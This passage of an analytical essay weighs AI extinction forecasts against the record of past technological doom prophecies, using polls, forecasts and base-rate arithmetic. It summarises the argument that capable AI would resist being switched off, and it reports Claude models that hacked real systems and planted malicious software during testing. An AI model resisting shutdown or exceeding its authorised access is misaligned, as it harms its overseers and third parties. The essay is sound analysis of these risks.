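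Anders and Jonas help explain why prophets speak out, and partly why they did so after 1918. Governments decide whether to go to war, so a frightened public could press them to disarm or to support the League of Nations. Factories had spread through thousands of private decisions, and no comparable body could have stopped them. But a prophet's wish to prevent disaster does not explain why the public believes the prophecy, and not every prophet thought prevention was possible. Attlee and Sagan wanted to change what governments did, but Ehrlich wrote that no programme could prevent the famines of the 1970s, and Smith thought all human efforts to avoid catastrophe would fail.

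Jonas's rule works best when precaution requires little sacrifice. Sunstein objects to such rules because precautions create dangers of their own, and Ehrlich's advice to stop sending food to some hungry countries is a clear example. The rule also doesn't help much when both choices could end in disaster. Fear of air war led Bertrand Russell to reject armed defence and led others to demand more bombers, and both sides could say they were taking the worst forecast seriously.

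## Artificial intelligence as the current case

People who fear artificial intelligence (AI) have divided in much the same way as people who feared the bomber. Some want everyone to stop building more powerful systems. Others have founded companies to build them first, hoping to do it more safely than their rivals. Both groups worry about a danger that people imagined before the electronic computer existed, but that became a mass fear only after 2022.

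### A danger without a date

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, argued in a newspaper letter that machines were evolving faster than living things and would one day rule over people. In 1920 the Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers revolt and exterminate humanity.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of a less obvious danger, that a machine might obey too literally. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, he wrote in 1949 that machines would do what people ask, "not what we ought to ask them to do". In a 1960 paper he added that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. Arthur Samuel of IBM replied that a machine has no will and puts out only what people have put in. This answers Čapek better than it answers Wiener,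 because a machine without a will can still carry out a badly worded instruction. Freethink counts Wiener among the prophets whose predictions did not come true, but Wiener had set no date, and the machines that worried him did not yet exist.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a cleverer one, which could build a cleverer one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought that people would probably build the first such machine before 2000, but they did not. Good was fairly hopeful, since he believed that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early and keeping it under control.

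Eliezer Yudkowsky, from the early 2000s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), turned these ideas into an argument for extinction. They argued that a system can be extremely capable and still pursue almost any goal, even a pointless one. It is more likely to achieve its goal if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so it has a reason to gather resources and resist its operators. People do not know how to give a system exactly the goals they intend, a problem that researchers call alignment. If Good was right about an intelligence explosion, a system with slightly wrong goals could become too powerful to correct before anyone noticed, and it could be dangerous without being hostile to people. Critics mainly doubt that real systems will pursue a single goal so relentlessly, or that progress will be too sudden for people to fix mistakes.

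Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom named a year. Researchers had several times believed they were close to human-level machines, but Landau-Taylor notes in Palladium that only specialists and keen futurists shared their excitement. He thinks the main thing recent campaigners have added to the old idea is the claim that it will happen soon.

### From ChatGPT to "AI 2027"

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The following March the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than the best then available for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but the laboratories did not stop. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with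 pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability or date. Yudkowsky went much further in *Time* magazine that spring, writing that the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under present conditions was that everyone on Earth would die.

The best-known dated scenario was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. In one ending, the developers slow down and keep control. In the other, they race, and an AI spreads biological weapons through major cities and sends drones after the survivors. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

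Ehrlich had called his scenarios possibilities, not predictions. Kokotajlo and colleagues said that their goal was "predictive accuracy", so readers can fairly hold them to a stricter standard. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year, but that their median dates, by which they gave the event an even chance of having happened, were later. The most likely year can fall well before the median. If an event has a 15% chance of happening in 2027 and a smaller chance in each of the next thirty years, 2027 is the most likely year even though the event probably won't have happened by the end of it.

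Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the co-authors, admits that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". Newspapers later reported that he had pushed back his forecast for the end of humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that reporters had compared his old most likely year with his new median. The complaint had some merit, but the co-authors had put the year in their title, which Lalande had not done with the unread paper on comets that frightened Paris.

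The same post lists the median dates that Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland have given for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI better than top human experts at virtually every mental task.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 by December | 2050 in July |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
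| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Forecast dates for AI first moved decades closer, then a few years further away, and in 2026 closer again, whereas the date of a failed prophecy usually moves later. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead brought forward their forecast for the automation of programming by more than a year because AI had improved faster than they expected (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Changes in both directions suggest that the forecasters respond to evidence, but the size of the changes suggests that nobody should plan around any one of their dates.

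### The dispute of autumn 2026

According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, responded that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill everyone, and that he put the chance above 10% within a decade. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considered current risks low and was describing a future without proper safeguards. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that days earlier Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders there had warned that AI was entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase.

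The argument grew in November, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated that AI was greatly speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They meant a system that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep. They called for an immediate industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

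Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, put the chance that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year at perhaps 20%. His full statement, quoted by Wennerberg (2026) in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, includes death, enslavement and collateral damage such as a major war, so the 20% covers more than extinction. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, thought AI might take over within six to twelve months. Other people who fear AI urged restraint in forecasting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half and worried that people were treating a possibility as the expected course of events.

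Hardly any of these statements both treats disaster as nearly certain and gives a date for it. The researchers who give dates mostly put the chance of disaster well below half. Yudkowsky is close to certain of disaster if anyone builds superintelligence, but he deliberately names no year. Readers can easily combine his certainty with other people's dates, just as Ehrlich's readers could combine his undated warning of oblivion with his dated prediction of famine.

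### High concern, low priority

Concern about extinction by AI has risen, fallen and risen again. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 American adults surveyed by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The share was 43% when YouGov asked again that November and, according to MarketingProfs, 36% by late 2024. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. Views of AI in general followed a similar path. Gallup (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

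The highest figure came just after Coxon's resignation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. It asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, which is a milder question than YouGov's, so part of the difference comes from the wording rather than from increased concern.

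Wording matters even more when pollsters ask how likely extinction is. SmarterArticles cites an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News in which 53% of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Eight months later, Jain reported that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Belief is unlikely to have halved while concern was rising, so many people probably have no settled opinion. AI ranks well down the list when people must choose between dangers. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents could pick up to three likely causes of extinction, and 16% picked AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war.

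Even fewer voters treated AI as a priority. In Jain's poll, a quarter of all voters thought extinction by AI was likely but did not rank AI among their two most important issues. Only about 2% both thought extinction likely and ranked AI that highly, so most of the 6% who gave AI that rank must have had other worries about it, such as jobs. In 1959, by contrast, 64% of Americans named war as the nation's most urgent problem.

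The fear of AI therefore seems to have entered the second stage of Downs's cycle, when dramatic events alarm the public, but without the urgency of the great nuclear alarms. Activism is also small in scale. The protest group Stop AI has chained members to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, but Wennerberg describes infighting and splits within the group. David Meyer's account of nuclear protest fits the events of September better than Downs's does, since Coxon was more or less an expert who had lost an argument inside an institution and then appealed to the public.

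Fear of AI has begun to divide people by politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals but stayed at about 45% among conservatives. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it, and 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards even if these delayed AI. Support for regulation does not by itself show belief in an AI apocalypse, since 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more afraid of people misusing AI, while 33% were more afraid of AI acting on its own.

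### How AI compares with the bomber and the famine

| | The bomber, 1932 | Famine, 1968 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected date | The next war | The 1970s | Often 2027 to 2035, for AI that outperforms experts |
| Form of the claim | It will happen | It will happen | Usually a probability |
| Remedy | International control of aviation | Limits on births | A pause and an international agreement |
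| Who gives the warning | Politicians and air force officers | Mostly scientists outside farming | Many people who build AI, as well as outsiders |
| Later trend | Bombers improved | Food grew faster than population | Capabilities have kept rising |

Warnings about AI resemble earlier predictions of technological doom. Ehrlich's imagined nuclear war of 1980 and the drones in *AI 2027* both make an abstract argument vivid, and both set the disaster within a few years. The call for an international agreement on AI follows the same reasoning as Attlee's call to remove airliners from national control.

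People have warned about their own technology before. Szilard warned about the atomic bomb he had helped develop, and Britain's Air Staff predicted what enemy bombers would do while commanding bombers of its own. But no aircraft manufacturer of the 1930s told its customers that its next model might wipe them out, whereas the leaders of several AI companies say something close to that about the models they are competing to build.

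Warnings about AI are harder to refute when they are given as probabilities. If everyone is still alive in 2036, Hubinger's estimate of a little over 10% will not have been proved wrong, because he thought survival much more likely than not. Someone who had put the chance at 1% would look only slightly better, because they would have given survival a 99% chance instead of about 90%. Repeated short-term estimates are easier to check. A forecaster who announces a 20% chance of disaster every year should expect five years in a row without one only about a third of the time, and ten only about a tenth of the time.

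AI also differs from some of the dangers that people stopped fearing because it has continued to move towards the abilities that the argument for doom requires. Nobody is known to have built a cobalt bomb or a free-living nanomachine, and within a few years harvests had grown faster than Ehrlich forecast. However, nuclear arsenals also moved towards what predictions of doom required for decades, and nuclear war has not happened.

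### What people have observed by late 2026

AI is already speeding up AI research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Measured proportionally, that share of a doubling is a speedup of 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7 times.

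This supports the first step of Good's argument, that machines can help to design better machines. An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to speed up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further discoveries. Research that has doubled in speed might keep accelerating or might settle at the new pace.

AI models have also broken into real computer systems without permission. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases that occurred while testers were measuring its Claude models' hacking skills. The testers had told the models that their environment was simulated, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. One model put malicious software into a public repository. The models had evidence that the systems were real, but discounted it and carried on with the task.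 Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned and reckless but found no attempt to conceal it. The incidents are a small-scale example of the danger Wiener described, in which a machine pursues its instructions past the point where a sensible person would have stopped. They are not evidence that the models were seeking power or trying to harm people.

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and much less because of safeguards or training. It called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review offers reassurance about the summer of 2026 but little about later models, because the main reason for it weakens as capabilities grow, and METR's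 November estimate suggests that they are growing faster than before.

None of these findings shows that AI will exterminate humanity. To do that, a system would need goals that led it to attempt extermination and the ability to defeat everyone who tried to stop it, and nobody has observed either. Researchers also haven't found a test that could settle the question in advance. Biologists could inject mice with altered bacteria and see whether the mice fell ill, but a weak AI's good behavior in a laboratory provides much less evidence about how a far stronger one would behave outside it.

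### "Possible" and "soon"

Landau-Taylor mainly objects in Palladium that AI doomsayers, like their predecessors, leap from claiming that an apocalypse is possible to claiming that it is near. He cites a long 2020 study in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would transform the world. She admitted assuming a "relatively unrealistic path" because it was simpler to analyse. He is equally unimpressed by surveys of AI researchers, since he sees no reason to think that many guesses about an unprecedented event add up to knowledge. He suspects that the calculations rest on little more than a shared feeling that the end is close.

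The forecasters' own record lends him some support. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they inferred from METR's estimate three months later. The model underestimated progress, which hardly comforts anyone who fears AI, but such a large error is a reason to put only limited trust in its forecasts for next year.

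However, Landau-Taylor judged in April 2026 that current technology did not seem especially close to destroying civilisation, and forecasters have since had measurements from inside a leading company. Lifland and colleagues extended several trends to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. The recent rate of progress gave July or September 2027, the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Although the agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the methods use overlapping evidence from much the same source and all assume that a trend will continue, the estimates are based on considerably more than a feeling.

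These trends are evidence only about when AI will be able to do AI research by itself. No comparable measurements connect that event to extinction, and Landau-Taylor's objection still mostly applies to that link.

### Company plans and advertising

The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, calls AI scenarios "design documents, not forecasts". He argues that scenario writers collect what engineers and executives say they want to build, investors give the companies enormous sums to build it, and the writers then expect admiration when events match the story. He also compares the predictions to the World3 model in *The Limits to Growth*, which he thinks used charts and numbers to make an old fear look objective.

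This is a good reason to be less impressed by successful predictions about AI's abilities. But a detailed plan backed by vast amounts of money makes those abilities more likely to arrive, so the objection strengthens the case that they will arrive soon. It does not address whether people could control the result. Recht claims that the companies want a machine god that would kill us or keep us as pets, but few of their leaders would describe their aims that way. *AI 2027* also favors a pause, which would wreck the plans it is supposedly advertising.

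Recht's stronger point is that forecasts can make a choice look inevitable. Such forecasts may partly be self-fulfilling prophecies in Merton's sense, since Landau-Taylor observes that Yudkowsky's warnings helped inspire Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to found the laboratories that now lead the field. Wennerberg makes a similar complaint about *AI 2040*, a later scenario from the same group. Its recommended plan still ends with superintelligence, reached more slowly and carefully, and it dismisses never building superintelligence as unrealistic. Someone who believes a technology may kill everyone should have a very good reason for rejecting a plan not to build it.

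A more cynical charge is that the alarm is marketing. The technology critic Paris Marx, whom Wennerberg quotes, calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products seem more powerful and distracts people from the products' ordinary harms. Companies do have an incentive to raise the alarm, because a product that might overpower humanity sounds valuable. However, commercial interest can also favour reassurance, as it did when IBM's expert answered Wiener in 1960. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that Hubinger's statement might complicate Anthropic's initial public offering. Marketing may explain why some executives repeat the warnings, but it does not explain where the warnings came from. Coxon gave up his job, and Yudkowsky was issuing warnings long before companies had chatbots to sell.

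Wennerberg accepts that the researchers are sincere but finds their calm bewildering, arguing that most people who expected a substantial chance of extinction next year would be distraught. Susan Fiske's work on nuclear war suggests otherwise. Americans who put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three mostly carried on as usual. In the Yahoo survey in which 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them helpful. A calm tone is therefore poor evidence that someone is lying. Ehrlich was sincere and still wrong, so sincerity is not good evidence that a prediction is correct.

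## What past false alarms say about the next one

Many people dismiss warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) because earlier warnings about other technologies came to nothing. James Lewis, writing for CSIS, regards fear of AI as the newest of several panics, every one of them mistaken. One of his examples is a magazine's announcement in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine. He writes that it entered an age of obesity instead. This is a track-record argument, which infers that a new doom prophecy is probably false because earlier ones did not come true. In full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

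1. Past predictions that a technology would end civilisation form a single class.
2. Every prediction in that class was false.
3. The prediction that AI will end civilisation belongs to the class.
4. Therefore, the prediction about AI is probably false.

Many of the people who fear AI could accept this conclusion. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) reports that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it above one in ten within a decade. People who give figures like these think humanity will probably survive. To disagree with them, a sceptic has to show that the chance is far below one in ten, which is much harder than showing that it is below one in two.

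### Counting the failures

Apart from AI, there have been about twelve main technological fears since 1918: bomber aircraft, nuclear war, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, scarcity and pollution, global warming, recombinant DNA, ozone loss, the Y2K bug, grey goo and particle colliders. How many of these were false alarms depends on how a false alarm is defined.

| Rule | Cases | False | True | Unsettled |
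|---|---|---|---|---|
| False if civilisation is still here | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, without the five marginal fears | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| False only if a date, a test or the feared event disproved it | 12 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| The same, without the five marginal fears | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| True if the danger was serious, even if civilisation was safe | 12 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The last five fears on the list are the marginal ones, which never led a large public to believe that civilisation was about to end. Under the stricter rule, events or tests have disproved only the predictions about the bomber, the famines of the 1970s, recombinant DNA, the year 2000 fault and the collider. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, so nobody knows whether one would end civilisation.

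The last row shows whether the people who raised the alarm had noticed a serious danger. They had in six cases: the bomber, nuclear weapons, fallout from tests, industrial pollution, ozone loss and warming. Someone else might classify a case or two differently, but the general result would be the same. The alarms have been a fairly good guide to where serious trouble lay, even though predictions of collapse have a terrible record.

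How we count averted dangers matters most. Governments restricted the chemicals that destroy ozone before anyone could find out how bad the damage would become. If we count such cases as false alarms, every successful warning makes the next one look less credible. But we should exclude a case only when there is good evidence that people's actions prevented the harm, as there is for ozone.

A sceptic can also lengthen the list of false alarms by adding other kinds of warning. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller 2026) includes the American ambassador Joseph Grew, who thought a war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world", and later alarm about the rise of Japan and about terrorism. Grew was wrong, but he was predicting a war, which need not end civilisation. Mueller's best example is the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who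 wrote in 1979 that the world was moving towards a strategic nuclear war and that nothing could be done to prevent it. But all of Mueller's examples are failed warnings, so we cannot tell from his list what share of warnings fail.

The broadest version of the argument covers almost any worry about anything new. The blog post *the doomers were right* (2025) gives a typical list, in which Socrates fears that books will ruin people's memories and others fear that coffee shops will destroy the social order. It adds that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee.

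Alexander rejected such comparisons in 2024. He replied that for every groundless worry there is a danger that worried people too little, such as tobacco or lead in petrol. A sceptic would have to show that false alarms outnumber neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has counted them or could. He also thinks that a single example would be weak evidence even if picked at random, and is almost no evidence when a debater went looking for it.

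He admits that people on his own side argue the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows only that experts are sometimes wrong.

Alexander's objection defeats the argument from coffee. It is weaker against a reasonably complete list of predictions that civilisation would end, because nobody picked those cases for having failed. Tobacco and lead killed enormous numbers of people but did not threaten civilisation, so they don't belong on that list. Of the predictions that do, more have failed than come true.

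### What eight failures can show

If people had made eight independent predictions of doom, each with a 10% chance of coming true, the chance that all eight would fail would have been 0.9⁸, or 43%. The table gives the chance that every prediction fails for different numbers of predictions.

| Chance that each comes true | 2 cases | 5 cases | 8 cases | 12 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 95% | 92% | 89% |
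| 10% | 81% | 59% | 43% | 28% |
| 25% | 56% | 24% | 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.02% |

Eight failures are therefore very strong evidence against the view that half of all predictions of doom come true, but weak evidence about whether the right figure is 1% or 10%. Eight failures would be unsurprising at either rate, and are only about 2.1 times as likely at 1% as at 10%. Someone who initially found the two figures equally plausible should now be about 68% confident in the lower one, which is hardly enough to dismiss the risk.

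Laplace, who had calculated the risk from comets, also devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event from a short record. The rule divides the number of times the event has happened, plus one, by the number of trials, plus two. After eight failed prophecies, the chance that the next one comes true is one in ten. After twelve it is one in fourteen, and after two it is one in four. The rule assumes that, before the first case, every chance from 0 to 100% was equally plausible. Most people would have started out more sceptical about the end of the world, so their estimate should be lower.

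The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, and some are not. The fears of nuclear war, fallout and nuclear winter all depended on whether a nuclear war broke out, so peace postponed all three. Counting them as one leaves five major fears instead of seven, and even if each had a 10% chance of coming true, there would be a 59% chance that none did.

The chance of catastrophe probably also changed from one technology to the next. Gas could not have killed everyone in 1918, and later weapons were far more destructive. If a bridge has carried eight lorries, each heavier than the last, that is good evidence that it can carry a ninth of ordinary weight, but much weaker evidence that it can carry the heaviest one yet.

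### Choosing what to compare AI with

A reference class is the set of past cases with which we compare a new one, and AI could belong to several. If we compare it with every technology that somebody said would end civilisation, civilisation has survived all twelve. If we compare it with technologies whose own developers raised the alarm, the cases include the atomic bomb, which was as destructive as they feared; recombinant DNA, which was not; and grey goo, which nobody has built. If the relevant class is machines that surpass people at every mental task, there are no past cases.

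Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, conclude that using the past to dismiss the risk from AI "stands on shaky ground", because AI progresses exponentially and unpredictably. But if AI is so unlike everything before it that we can learn nothing from its past, then alarmed forecasters, who regularly extend past trends to predict when superhuman AI will arrive, have no basis for doing so.

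A better way to choose is to ask why the earlier predictions failed and whether the same reason applies to AI. The casualty forecasts for the bomber failed mainly because planners multiplied by a bad number, which is reassuring about AI only if its forecasters have made a similar mistake. The famine forecast failed because farmers, traders and plant breeders responded to a shortage while it was still developing. That reason could well apply to AI if systems cause smaller disasters first and people have time to correct them, but not if an AI became too powerful to stop before anyone saw the need. Much of the disagreement about whether the track record is relevant is therefore about how suddenly the danger would arrive.

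### The anthropic shadow

Anyone who checks whether humanity has died out will find that it has not, however small or large the dangers it faced. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would leave no observers. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that nobody would have survived to observe.

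Their main example is a volcano so large that its eruptions might kill everyone. Suppose each period has a 50% chance of an eruption, and life has a 10% chance of surviving one. In a given period, the chance of an eruption that life survives is then 5%, and the chance of no eruption is 50%. Among worlds where life survives the period, 5 in 55, or one in eleven, had an eruption. Survivors would therefore see eruptions in about 9% of periods, although the true chance is 50%, which is 5.5 times as high.

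If p is the chance of an event and q the chance of surviving it, the true chance is (1 − p + pq)/q times the frequency survivors can expect to see. This ratio grows without limit as q approaches zero. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a similar model to define an "anthropic overconfidence parameter". It also considers the asteroid that struck Earth 65 million years ago. Only an impact within a narrow range of sizes would have led to human beings, so we should expect to find one of about the right size in our past.

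Max Tegmark and Bostrom raised the same worry about particle colliders in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). Suppose a cosmic disaster sterilised the average region of space every thousand years. Observers anywhere would still find that their planet had survived, so the Earth's long survival seems to be no evidence that such disasters are rare. They therefore looked at when planets formed. If such disasters were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had reached them, but the Earth formed rather late. They concluded that such disasters strike less than once in a billion years.

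The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks the correction is unnecessary. He compares two studies of people on a Mediterranean diet. In the first, a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence that the diet is healthy, because he chose them for having lived so long. In the second, he chooses ten people at random in their youth and all of them reach 100, which is excellent evidence that the diet is healthy. People who believe in the anthropic shadow treat humanity like the people in the first study, but Thomas argues that nobody picked out humanity because it had survived.

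He accepts that, among survivors, the number of eruptions understates the true rate. But survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and he shows that the two effects cancel out.

Suppose, for example, that people have lived through 22 periods and counted two eruptions, and that the chance of an eruption in each period is either one in two or one in eleven. The count, taken alone, fits the more dangerous world, where survivors should expect to count exactly two eruptions. But life would have had only about one chance in 500,000 of lasting 22 periods in that world, compared with a 15% chance in the safer one. When we combine the two pieces of evidence, the record favours the safer world by about 5,000 to one. We would get the same ratio from a coin that had landed heads twice in 22 tosses.

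Thomas argues that we can learn from the Earth's survival even though we could not have observed anything else. In Thomas's example, a Martian watches the Earth from a safe distance and could have seen it destroyed. The Martian should conclude from the Earth's survival that eruptions are probably rare, and a person on Earth who knows the same facts has no reason to conclude otherwise.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It gets the anthropic shadow argument to work only by assuming a very large number of inhabited planets and a very specific choice of whom to count as observers like us. Bostrom himself had argued that we should trust such reasoning only when its conclusion does not depend much on that choice.

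Thomas has the stronger case, and the anthropic shadow would cover only part of the record anyway. Most of the prophets since 1918 predicted a collapse that would leave survivors to write its history. A student essay, *nuclear fine tuning how many worlds have been destroyed*, extends the argument to any disaster that would greatly reduce the population, on the grounds that fewer people would be left to look back. This depends even more on the disputed way of counting observers. A sceptic may therefore use humanity's survival as evidence, but the arithmetic still limits how much it can prove.

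### What near misses add

The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. If the chance of one had been 5% a year, the chance of avoiding it for that long would have been only 2%. At 1% a year it would have been 46%, and at 0.1% a year, 93%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore good evidence that the risk was below 5% a year, but it doesn't help us much in judging whether the risk was 1% or 0.1%.

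Near misses can help in judging predictions of disaster because they leave witnesses and happen more often than the disaster itself. In October 1962, one officer's veto kept a Soviet submarine crew from using nuclear weapons. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a false alarm. The system's satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

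To estimate the danger from such events, we need to know how often they happen and how likely each is to end in war. Suppose, for illustration, that the crisis of 1962 had a one-in-five chance of becoming a nuclear war and the false alarm of 1983 a one-in-twenty chance. The chance of getting through both would have been 76%, so peace would be no surprise. Yet these two events alone would have contributed an average risk of about 0.3% a year since 1949, and there were other scares. Someone who looked only at the absence of war could easily miss a risk of that size.

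How close each event came to war is a matter of judgement. Petrov did not control any missiles. His superiors would have had to believe the warning, and Soviet leaders would then have had to order an attack in response to a warning of only five missiles, when a real first strike would probably have involved hundreds. A sceptic can reasonably count 1983 as a case in which the safeguards worked, although they worked because one man doubted his instruments, and another officer might have passed the warning on. An estimate of how close an event came to war should depend on how many safeguards were left and whether the same mistake could have defeated all of them.

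If Thomas is right, the observed frequency of near misses is a fair guide to the true frequency. Secrecy, which hid the submarine incident for decades, is a bigger source of error than the anthropic shadow.

Near misses also help separate the real dangers on the list from the imaginary ones. There have been several with nuclear weapons, but none with laboratories splicing DNA or the collider at CERN. Their absence is reassuring only if small accidents would normally come before a large one. The AI break-ins of 2026 were much smaller accidents, and no AI system is known to have come close to killing large numbers of people by its own choice.

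### Mueller, Alexander and Landau-Taylor

Mueller expects AI to follow the usual pattern, in which nothing happens and the alarmists move on to another fear. He thinks today's prophets are more careful than Morgenthau, who did not hedge his prediction. If humanity is still here in ten years, those who put the chance of extinction at 10% "will be free to proclaim triumphally that they were 90 percent right".

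One of Mueller's reasons for calm weakens his case. He approves of a *New York Times* editorial which held that society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If restraint helped humanity survive nuclear weapons, the danger may have been real despite that survival. This suggests that people should decide to restrain AI, which is what many of the alarmists want.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies to sceptics by examining their predictions. He recalls a 2022 dispute about why language models could not solve simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to overcome this and Pinker did not. In 2023 Pinker wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Later models did the sums easily, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics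 of fluids.

This is a fair use of a track record because it concerns one person's repeated judgements about one subject. It is a good reason to discount Pinker's doubts about how capable AI will become. It is much weaker evidence against his claim that most stories of extinction by AI are "preposterous", because a forecaster can underestimate a machine's abilities and still be right that it will not kill everyone.

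Writing in Palladium, Landau-Taylor gives the track record a more limited role. He wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits and to insist on an argument that covers every step. He thinks tales of technological doom have a huge audience, so a prediction can win fame and the support of respected experts even when its argument has large gaps.

If, for example, 90% of truly dangerous technologies provoke a famous alarm but only 30% of harmless ones do, a famous alarm triples the odds that a technology is dangerous. If harmless technologies provoke alarms just as often as dangerous ones, an alarm is no evidence of danger, and only the argument behind it matters. The past century suggests that alarms about the end of civilisation are closer to this second case than alarms about serious harm are.

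Landau-Taylor's approach is the most sensible of the three, but it is hard to use on its own. Few people can check a technical argument about AI, and plausible arguments with no obvious gap have turned out to be wrong before. A track record can supply a starting estimate, which the technical evidence should raise or lower. Someone might start with a 5% chance that AI is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 19. Finding evidence that is four times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe would change the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17%. Two people who disagree about AI could use this method to find out whether they disagree about the history or the technical evidence.

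### Holding a 10% forecast to account

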